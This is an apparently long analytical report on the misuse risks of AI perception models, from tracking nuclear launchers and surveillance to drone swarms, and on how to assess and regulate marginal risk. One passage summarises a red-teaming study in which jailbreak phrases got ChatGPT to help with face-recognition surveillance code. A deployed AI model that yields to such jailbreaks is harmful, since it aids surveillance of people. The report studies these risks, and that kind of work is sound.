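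To disarm a rival, an attacker has to observe the rival's mobile weapons, identify them in the images, track them until the warheads land, and destroy them at the same time as the rival's other weapons. A leader also has to be confident enough to order the attack. A perception model does much of the identifying and tracking.

### Finding a missile on a truck

Suppose a launcher travels at speed v, and a satellite last photographed it t hours ago. It could now be anywhere in a circle with this area:

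`A = π (v t)²`

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after it is detected, but only 35 after five minutes. Hills and a lack of roads rule out much of that area. The launcher can also keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. In a 30-minute flight it could travel 20 kilometres, so the area would be about 1,260 square kilometres even if the detector had found it at the moment of firing. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) notes that a submarine's missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would reduce the area to about 140 square kilometres. The defender can quadruple any of these areas by driving twice as fast.

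Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, discussed this search in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thinks it suits AI well. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides training pictures. Software could reduce the area an attacker has to bombard by orders of magnitude. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, calls computer vision for tracking vehicles and launchers "mature" and says the remaining problem is adoption.

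The satellites limit detection more than the software does. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that ordinary satellite cameras have a usable view of the land about 30 per cent of the time because of darkness and cloud. They checked the weather in 2021 at four American bomber and submarine bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

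Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to cost too much. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so an equivalent fleet would need about 2,100 of them and cost very roughly $10–20 billion, which a rich state could afford. Detection software is also spreading to states without such fleets. UNITED24 Media's *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* cites a report that Iran has used automatically labelled commercial images to plan strikes.

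The defender can respond with cheap disguises. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to hide a missile in a vehicle that would have been indistinguishable from a common lorry in satellite pictures. SOFREP's *China Raises the Stakes* reports that pictures circulated online in December 2025 appear to show Chinese launchers disguised as construction cranes, though this is weak evidence. Lalwani also mentions tunnels, decoys and netting over roads. False alarms help the defender too, because a detector that wrongly flags one lorry in 1,000 would produce 300 false targets among 300,000 lorries, and an attacker might need a warhead for each.

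An attacker also has to know how many launchers there are. A small arsenal like North Korea's should be the easiest to destroy, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes missile bases there in narrow mountain valleys, with the launchers underground. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that the country had deployed "10 or fewer" intercontinental missiles. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found this surprisingly low, since North Korea seemed to have 17 to 21 complete launchers for them and at least 27 more in production. If the low estimate is wrong, an attacker who relied on it would stop looking too soon.

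### Submarines and certainty

The argument that detection could make a disarming strike possible is weakest for submarines. Seawater blocks radar and most light, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would probably make the attack a disaster for the attacker.

Pimpale thinks money could solve much of this. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then launch large numbers of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and send underwater drones to follow them. He points to research in which moving submarines left wakes that radar could detect.

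Fetter and Sankaran are more sceptical about wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which satellite radar might detect in its most detailed mode, but only if the operators already know where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Pimpale's lasers could reach submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas had already objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were vulnerable.

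Pimpale's argument depends on cheap engineering to supply the satellites, the underwater drones and the interceptors for any missiles that survived the attack. Even if he is right, then, better detectors would not be the main cause of a catastrophe.

The number of launchers matters as much as the chance of destroying each one. If each of n launchers has an independent chance p of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is pⁿ. The table also gives the chance that at most two survive, because Lalwani thinks US missile defence would probably stop a lone missile but do much worse against a barrage.

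| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers: none survives | 20: at most two survive | 100 launchers: none survives | 100: at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 68% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.9% | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Small arsenals are clearly in more danger than large ones. But the table makes the attacker's position look better than it is, because nobody could know which row applied. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival may keep some of its disguises and decoys out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker cannot test its detectors against them. One new disguise could also hide every launcher at once, in which case the misses would not be independent.

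Lalwani asks whether a president would believe and act on an AI system's claim to know with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes optimists who go further, arguing that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough.

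### Fear of a first strike

Better detection could still make nuclear war more likely if the other side merely believed that it might lose its weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired US general, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that states' beliefs about technical progress affect the nuclear risks they accept.

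A worried state might build more missiles, allow its leaders less time to decide, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Defense Priorities, a US think tank that favours military restraint, reports that some observers fear smaller nuclear states would have a reason to strike early and massively, before they lost the ability. Detectors could make such suspicions hard to settle. Other countries would see thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice a sudden improvement in software that sorts existing images.

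However, Lieber and Press report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War, and no nuclear war followed. Better detection can also calm fears, because it lets states count each other's weapons and check compliance with treaties. The step from fear to war is therefore the weakest in this version of the route, although this version requires much less of the technology than a successful disarming strike does.

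### The false alarm of 1983

A state that plans to launch on warning also depends on its own detectors being right. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the siren and the word "launch" on the screen in front of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer near Moscow. He decided the report was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected at high altitude for rocket exhaust, according to Artificial Weapons, a website about military AI.

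The system had no goals and did not control any missiles. It made an ordinary detection error on an input its designers had not prepared it for. Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so the report was more likely to be a mistake. A detector that scored each launch separately could not have drawn this conclusion, because doing so requires considering what an attacker would want to achieve.

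It is uncertain how close this incident came to war. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the report too, or waited for ground radar to confirm it. A false alarm leads to catastrophe only if all of these further checks fail, which is the least likely step in the process. But a state that fears a disarming strike has a reason to remove some of the checks to save time.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the US research organisation CNA, lists gaps in training data, misplaced trust and shorter decision times among the risks. The data problem is unusually severe because no early-warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear attack. CNA also expects that AI could help nuclear forces survive an attack, which would give leaders more time to check an alarm.

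A large nuclear war would easily meet Chin's standard for a catastrophe. Whether it would be existential is much less clear, because that depends on how much smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and how many survivors could grow food.

### Whether surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent

A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The worry is therefore older than current AI.

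The argument that detectors could contribute to a global catastrophe begins with the labour they save. Secret police who no longer had to choose whom to watch could find organisers early and arrest them before a movement grew. People who expected this would also censor themselves, as in Kasirzadeh's imagined 2035. There is some evidence for part of this argument. In the Chinese data, face recognition appeared to weaken the effect of conditions that favour protest.

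A surveillance system is most vulnerable to disloyalty among the people who run it. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and they knew that protests were growing in 1989. But the Soviet Union would not send troops to save the government, and the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowd. More information would not have changed either decision.

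Most dictators also fall to people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. If cameras had prevented every uprising, they would have stopped about a tenth of these departures.

A ruler could point the cameras at generals and ministers as well. That would make it harder for them to meet in secret but also give great power to whoever controlled the cameras. Lavrentiy Beria ran Stalin's secret police and knew more about his colleagues than almost anyone, and they arrested him with the army's help within four months of Stalin's death. Dictatorships also have to survive economic failure, the death of the ruler and foreign pressure, and a face-recognition system helps little with those.

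Detectors could plausibly make some dictatorships last longer. This would fit accumulative risk better than decisive risk, because the damage would come from many governments slowly losing the habits and institutions that let people replace their rulers. The argument that these dictatorships could become permanent would be stronger if rulers no longer needed soldiers who might refuse to shoot, which is one reason to worry about autonomous weapons.

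### Weapons by the million

Perception models are much more necessary for drones that find and attack people without a pilot than for a disarming strike or a police state. Critics of such weapons fear that a small group could release a million of them at once, which would be impossible if each weapon needed an operator.

A thousand pilots could carry out a million attacks in 100 days if each flew ten a day, so the need for pilots limits an attacker less than it might seem. Perception removes that need, and the resulting autonomy would let the attacker carry out the same number of attacks in one night, keep going despite jamming, and avoid asking 1,000 people to take part in a massacre. Not needing those people may matter most, since mass killing has usually required many willing participants.

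The supply of drones limits how many people they could kill. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, while fighting for its survival. If one drone in ten killed someone, a rate chosen only for illustration, killing 3 million people would take 30 million drones, and killing everyone alive would take 80 billion. If every second drone killed someone, the figures would be 6 million and 16 billion. A large industrial state could perhaps meet the threshold for a catastrophe, but extinction by this method looks far out of reach.

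The hardest step is getting that many drones to that many people. Small drones typically fly for less than an hour, so someone has to carry them close to their targets, along with the batteries and explosives. People can go indoors, put up nets or shoot drones down, and armies are building interceptors. A state that could overcome these obstacles would probably have bombers and artillery that could do similar damage, so the perception model would add less destructive power than its role in the weapon suggests.

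A surprise attack on a few valuable targets is much easier than hunting civilians. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at their bases. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that the drones hit 40 aircraft, and that by some expert estimates up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers may have been damaged or destroyed. Many of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. Cheap drones may therefore raise the risk of a global catastrophe more by threatening nuclear forces than by hunting civilians.

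### A drug-discovery model without goals

These limits come from what detectors do, rather than from their lack of goals. One way to check this is to compare them with a drug-discovery model, which also lacks goals. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a model that proposes molecules for new medicines. Their company normally used it to avoid toxic substances, but for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had it search for toxic ones instead. Within hours it had proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

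The experiment measured what the model proposed and did not show that anyone could make a weapon this way. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. Some candidates might be unstable or nearly impossible to produce. An attacker would also need materials, skill and a way to deliver the substance, and could use a known poison instead. Kasirzadeh cites the work as evidence that such models can substantially lower technical barriers, but the experiment did not test what a person could do with the proposals.

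Later assessments have paid more attention to biology and to these practical steps. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could help design individual molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that a model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. The researchers had started from a well-known virus and excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data, so the result is a long way from a new human disease, but it made the National Academies' conclusion look less secure. Chin wrote the same month that there were no credible claims yet of AI suggesting previously unknown ways to develop biological weapons.

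Neither the drug model nor a detector has goals, and in both cases a person has to choose the harmful use and carry out the remaining steps. But the possible harm differs greatly. A truck detector can help destroy only as many trucks as an army has missiles for, while a biological design tool could in principle help someone make a pathogen that spreads from person to person without further effort by its maker.

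A detection model's lack of agency is a poor guide to how severe its misuse could be, but it helps in judging how misuse could begin and where to intervene. A model without goals will not start an attack by itself, so people would have to carry it out, and others can refuse them the materials, money and cooperation they need.

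## How to assess misuse separately from loss of control

To assess misuse, an assessor has to study the people who might use a detector and the other tools they could use instead. For example, the assessor needs to find out whether a police ministry would want the detector and whether the ministry already has something just as good. An engineer can learn a lot about whether the detector might pursue goals of its own by studying how its developers trained it and whether its reports would change if their effects changed. Those studies don't show who would use the detector or what else they could use.

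### What the model tends to do and what people can do with it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the testing of general-purpose models into two parts: whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and how likely it is to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as its developers intended. Under this rule, a model with such capabilities counts as highly dangerous even if tests find that it has little propensity to use them harmfully.

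Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and spreading to other computers. A plain detector would score close to zero on most of them. But Shevlane and colleagues point out that users can sometimes supply a missing capability themselves or get it from other people. A ministry that wants to arrest protesters already has planners and police officers, so it needs only the detector.

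A chatbot's propensities matter for misuse as well as for loss of control, because it can refuse a request. A detector cannot refuse based on the user's purpose, because it receives only pixels, and a photograph of a crowd looks the same whether the user wants to find a lost child or a strike organiser. Any safeguard has to come from the program around the detector or from the people who control access to it.

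A misuse assessment can also compare the model with a baseline, the harm people would cause without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates this baseline for language models from historical rates and past cases, then estimates how much harm the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. For a detector, the misuse baseline would include the spying criminals did before detectors existed. Loss of control has no comparable earlier cases because it requires an AI system.

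| | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the model tend to do? | Who could use it, for what, and what does it add? |
| Main evidence | Training method, internal workings, tests of behaviour | Past misuse, likely users, costs, other tools |
| Comparison | None available | What the same people could do without the model |
| What makes the result out of date | Retraining, or a new system built around the model | New users, new substitutes, release of the weights |

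The entries in the right-hand column don't depend on whether the model is an agent, so people who disagree about whether a detector has goals can still agree on who would buy it.

### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They had large general-purpose models with public weights in mind, but the steps also suit a detector. For a model that could help a ministry identify protesters, they would be:

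1. Identify the threat. Name the harmful use, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have, such as cameras and a database of faces.
2. Describe the existing risk. Find out how often the ministry already identifies protesters through informers and phone records.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as masks, courts and data-protection law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds something to the existing risk, given those defences.
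5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. Four of the seven gave no evidence about the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues say that these four studies do not show by themselves that open models increase the risk, though this does not make the studies wrong.

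The result of the first four steps can be written as a product:

`added harm = N × (s₁ − s₀) × H`

N is the number of actors who would try the harmful use if the model were available. Their success rate is s₁ with the model and s₀ without it, and H is the harm from each success. For actors who would never have tried without the model, s₀ is zero.

Suppose 50 private investigators try to follow someone illegally through a city's cameras. If 40 per cent (20) would succeed without the model and 50 per cent (25) with it, the model adds 5 successes, but an assessor who forgot the baseline would attribute all 25 to the model.

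It is better to make the calculation separately for each kind of actor, because a model that makes a lone stalker ten times as effective may add almost nothing for a security service with a thousand analysts. The calculation should also include defences, because s₁ falls if people learn to avoid the model.

The assessment should also subtract the benefits that existing tools already provide. If a rescue team already has a good detector, a second one of equal quality saves few additional lives. The assessment should report the remaining benefits alongside the harms without using them to offset the harms, because the two usually affect different people, such as a hiker who is rescued and a protester who goes to prison.

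### Choosing the baseline

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the same number of stalkers try, a model that triples their success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent is less of a problem than one that raises it from 40 to 50 per cent.

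Deciding which existing tools to count is harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, and notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The argument is sound for a single release but can fail for a series of releases.

For example, suppose free tools let 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5 percentage points. Each year a company releases a detector that raises the success rate by another 3 points. After ten releases, all of them within the rule, the success rate is 40 per cent.

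Bengio made this objection in the first *International AI Safety Report*, and concluded that companies or regulators first need a stable limit on the total risk they will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope". A company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so a mistaken release remains part of the baseline for judging later ones.

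Counting competitors' future models leads to a similar problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. One remedy is to compare every release with the tools available today, to show what it adds, and with those available in a fixed year, to show how much the whole series has added.

### Three detectors compared

The three models below differ in most parts of the calculation. One counts wild animals in aerial photographs. Another re-identifies people across cameras, which means it recognises when someone who has left one camera's view appears in another's, without necessarily knowing their name. The last finds military vehicles in satellite images. The ranks, from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), are illustrative and based on judgement rather than measurement.

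| | Counts animals | Re-identifies people | Finds military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who would try to misuse it (N) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gain in their success rate (s₁ − s₀) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harm per success (H) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Civilian and defensive benefit | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Poachers are the obvious people to misuse the animal counter, but few have suitable aircraft, and a local tracker may find a rhinoceros just as well. The model saves conservationists weeks of looking through photographs.

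Many more organisations could misuse re-identification, because police forces, employers and shopping centres already have cameras. Without the model, staff have to follow a person from screen to screen, which they can do for a few people but not a whole crowd. The model can help find a lost child, but its more common civilian use is to study how crowds move, and ordinary counting can do much of that without linking sightings of the same person.

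The vehicle finder is useful only to a customer with satellite images, and usually only to one that also has weapons. Rich armies have similar software, so it mainly helps states that can buy images but lack analysts. A single successful strike using its detections could kill the crews of a whole column. The same detections could warn a country that its neighbour is preparing to invade, or help inspectors check an arms agreement. Whether a strike counts as misuse depends on who attacks whom, so an assessor has to state whose uses count as harmful before ranking anything.

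Ranks show only order, so multiplying them would be meaningless. The animal counter is lowest on all three factors, so the product of its actual values must also be the lowest, but the ranks don't show which of the other two systems is worse. If re-identification has ten times as many potential misusers and the gains in success are equal, a successful use of the vehicle finder would have to do more than ten times as much harm for the vehicle finder to be worse.

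### What changes the answer

Releasing a model's weights mainly raises N. The rise could be large for re-identification, because many organisations already have the cameras. For the vehicle finder, the rise is limited by the number of buyers who can get recent satellite images, and image sellers can still refuse a customer. After release, the developer can also no longer see how people use the model or cut them off.

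Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can move a model from one column to another. The animal counter has learned to find small shapes in large aerial photographs. With some labelled pictures of people or trucks, an engineer could probably retrain it to find those instead, so its low ranks apply only to the model as released.

But the assessor should count only the work that this model saves. General vision models such as DINOv3 already provide features for finding almost anything. Say an army needs 2,000 labelled images to build a truck detector from a general model, and 1,500 if it starts from the animal counter. The counter has saved the army from labelling 500 images, which would take about eight hours at one minute each.

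Training data can be more important than weights. Correctly labeled photographs of rare missile launchers are hard to collect, and anyone who has them can use them to train later generations of detectors too. Re-identification data raises a further problem because it contains pictures of real people.

The misuse risk a model adds can change when substitutes appear, even if the model stays the same. If another developer publishes an equally good re-identification model, this one adds almost nothing for anyone who can run the other. But a stalker who wants to avoid notice can't fully replace it with a service that records its users. For general-purpose models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the amount of risk that open weights add over closed ones as still unclear.

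### Checklists and X-risk sheets

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Their paper is about the most advanced general-purpose models. They point out that most existing AI risk standards were developed for narrow systems, so a detector's developer has more established guidance to work from than the developers of those models do.

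Researchers in language technology seem to worry about misuse more than they act on it. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of these researchers that received 48 complete responses. Of the respondents, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8 per cent said they did nothing. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. People who care about the subject were probably also more likely to finish the survey.

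Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions. The first is whether the researchers have stated the intended use of their work. The next four are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. The last three cover what the researchers and their institution have done about possible misuse, including ethics training and review.

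The checklist is for language research, but its questions make sense for vision. However, nearly every detector gets a "yes" for surveillance and military use. A cautious author would tick both boxes for the animal counter as well as for re-identification, and the checklist has no question about how much the work adds to what people can already do. Kaffee and colleagues regard the list as a starting point for discussion, and it works well enough for that purpose.

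Their definition of dual use causes more difficulty because it excludes work whose main purpose is harmful and distinguishes violence from sanctions, meaning penalties that those in power regard as justified. A government that jails protesters will call this a lawful penalty, so the definition, read literally, could leave out one of the main misuses of re-identification, even though the checklist asks about surveillance by governments.

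The X-risk sheet in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) instead has 15 questions to help researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk from advanced AI. Eight are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI systems, six are about whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and the last is for anything else. One of the questions is whether the work advances general abilities such as classification, planning or data compression.

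A researcher with a new detection method might well tick the box for classification, whether the method counts antelopes or tanks. The notes to the sheet list weaponised AI and AI-supported totalitarianism among the hazards, so the researcher could raise misuse. But the sheet has no question about who would use the work or what they could do without it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in a sheet for adversarial training, a method that makes image classifiers harder to fool. They count it as a contribution to safety because an advanced AI system should not be able to exploit mistakes in the model that judges its behaviour. Someone assessing misuse would add that the method could help a surveillance camera recognise a person in disguise. Both judgements can be right, so it is better not to combine them in a single score.

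### The i-CIR image-retrieval release

*Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) introduces i-CIR, a set of test images for a task in which a user supplies a picture of a particular object and a short text, such as a photograph of a Greek temple and "at sunset". The program has to find other pictures of that same temple at sunset. The set contains about 750,000 images and covers 202 objects, including landmarks, fictional characters and consumer products.

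The researchers warn that a program that recognises one temple can also recognise one house, one car or one rare handbag, so someone could use it to track a person through their belongings. They avoided images with faces or number plates where they could, pixelated the faces that remained, and released the images only for testing. Their search scripts block sensitive keywords, and their licence forbids surveillance, though they admit that a determined adversary could ignore the licence.

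The i-CIR paper argues that a model tested on its images cannot perform surveillance without further training on sensitive data. This is a reasonable defence of the images, which would be of little use for surveillance. It is less convincing for the paper's retrieval method, which needs no training. A user can apply the method directly to a general model that links pictures and text, and the handbag example requires no faces.

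On i-CIR, the paper's method scored up to 34.4 for mean average precision, compared with 28.5 for the best earlier method tested. The relevant gain for misuse is therefore about 6 points rather than 34, and both methods would still make many mistakes. Nobody has tested how such a gain would affect a stalker's success rate, but the comparison gives a rough idea of what the method adds, which is more informative than knowing only that surveillance is possible.

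### How much skill misuse requires

A released model is of little use to someone who cannot connect it to cameras, store the results and search them. Chatbots may be making these tasks easier. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026), researchers sent 110 surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were plain instructions, and half used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

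ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. When the researchers added a short jailbreak phrase to the start of the 22 plain requests that had failed, 8 succeeded. The answers to plain requests included code to search a folder of photographs for a given face, and a design for a system to recognise faces from 500 cameras at once. Requests about physical infrastructure succeeded 12 times out of 15.

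These figures apply to the requests the researchers chose and do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers sent most requests only once, and one person judged all the answers, though two language models' ratings matched that person's between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of the time. The public website did not show which version of the model was answering.

The study also has no baseline, because the researchers rated what ChatGPT wrote without comparing people who used it with people who had only a search engine. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information probably exists elsewhere, but argue that the chatbot helps by collecting it, adapting it and answering follow-up questions. They expect skilled engineers to gain little and less skilled people or poorer states to gain more.

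If they are right, an assessor of a new detector should no longer assume each user needs an engineer. That raises N for re-identification, which depends mostly on ordinary cameras and software. The change matters less for the vehicle finder, since a chatbot cannot supply satellite images or missiles.

### Whether licences and access limits work

Direct evidence of how well licences work is scarce because people who break them rarely disclose it. A licence can influence companies and universities that have lawyers and reputations, but it probably has almost no influence on an intelligence service. The i-CIR release uses a standard Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and adds a ban on surveillance. A police force could claim that its work is not commercial, so the protection depends on the added ban.

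Attempts to limit who can use a model have also failed. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies appeared online within about a week. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing copies but can't delete them from other people's computers.

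Datasets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. DukeMTMC, a video dataset for re-identification research, showed more than 2,000 people on Duke University's campus. Duke withdrew it in 2019 after criticism in the press. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers kept using it, partly because other datasets contained copies.

A developer has more control over how a model is used if it keeps the model on its own servers. Hussain and Vincent cite a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to help with code for a program to monitor social media for human rights protests. OpenAI could ban these accounts because the requests passed through its servers, although nobody knows how many similar users it missed.

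Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies hosting open models could help developers watch for misuse. This works less well for detectors, because many run on a chip inside the camera, where no host sees them. A user can also copy a closed detector by submitting many photographs and training a new model on the bounding boxes it returns. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind make it futile to restrict weights.

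Trying to prevent copying of a model can still help, because copying costs money and the owner may notice a million requests from one customer. But the risk of copying is a good reason to protect the inputs as well as the model. Face databases, camera networks and recent satellite images are harder to copy than model weights, and their owners can still cut off a user after copies of the model have spread.

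### European and American law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates uses rather than models. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of biometrics, meaning data about people's bodies or behaviour. Police may use live face recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and using biometrics to infer things such as someone's political opinions.

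Most other systems that identify people at a distance count as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and in most cases at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

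Re-identification may fall partly outside these rules. A system that matches faces with a database of names clearly identifies people, but one that only matches a red coat between two cameras might not process biometric data. An officer could still use that match to find the person and ask for her name.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would exclude a vehicle finder built for an army. A company that sold the same program to journalists would be covered, but would have few duties because finding vehicles is not on the high-risk list.

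Export law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. Under a 2021 EU regulation, exporters need a licence for cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list if the authorities tell them that a buyer may use the items for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who discover this themselves must report it. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, face recognition for analysing stored video could qualify, but not automatically. A general detector probably would not qualify.

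In January 2020, the United States tried a narrower rule that required a licence to export some software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, to any country except Canada. The rule applied only to software that was specially designed to train a neural network to find objects and that included a graphical interface in which the user marks examples. A finished detector without such an interface could fall outside the definition.

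The control was temporary. The Commerce Department could keep it for one year and then renew it, and did so in 2021 and 2022, extending it to January 2023. Such a control lapses unless the department renews it again or makes it permanent, so the 2020 rule may no longer apply. The current control list shows whether it does. US export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can download freely, which would include most published detectors.

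### What compute thresholds miss

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, which brings further duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as does SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.

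DINOv3 is one of the largest vision models whose developers have published its training time. Siméoni and colleagues report about 61,440 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the version with 7 billion parameters. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which gives an upper limit for the training:

`61,440 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ operations`

Chips usually run at well under half their maximum speed in training, so the true figure is probably nearer 2 × 10²³. For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues give a figure of 3.3 million hours on an older chip for the Llama 2 language models.

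| Training run or rule | Operations |
|---|---|
| Detector fine-tuned for a day on 8 H100 chips (invented) | At most 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | At most 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2, all sizes together | At most 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| US threshold of 2023, and California's | 10²⁶ |

DINOv3's training compute was at most 1/20 of the European threshold and 1/200 of the American ones. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines usually count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. DINOv3 probably meets the first condition but not the second, because it outputs only features.

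Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for vision models, as the 2023 order did for models trained mainly on biological sequences, where the limit was 10²³ operations. But an animal counter, a tumour detector and a vehicle finder may need about the same amount of computing, because the number of operations does not depend on what the labels are. A limit low enough to cover the vehicle finder would then cover all three.

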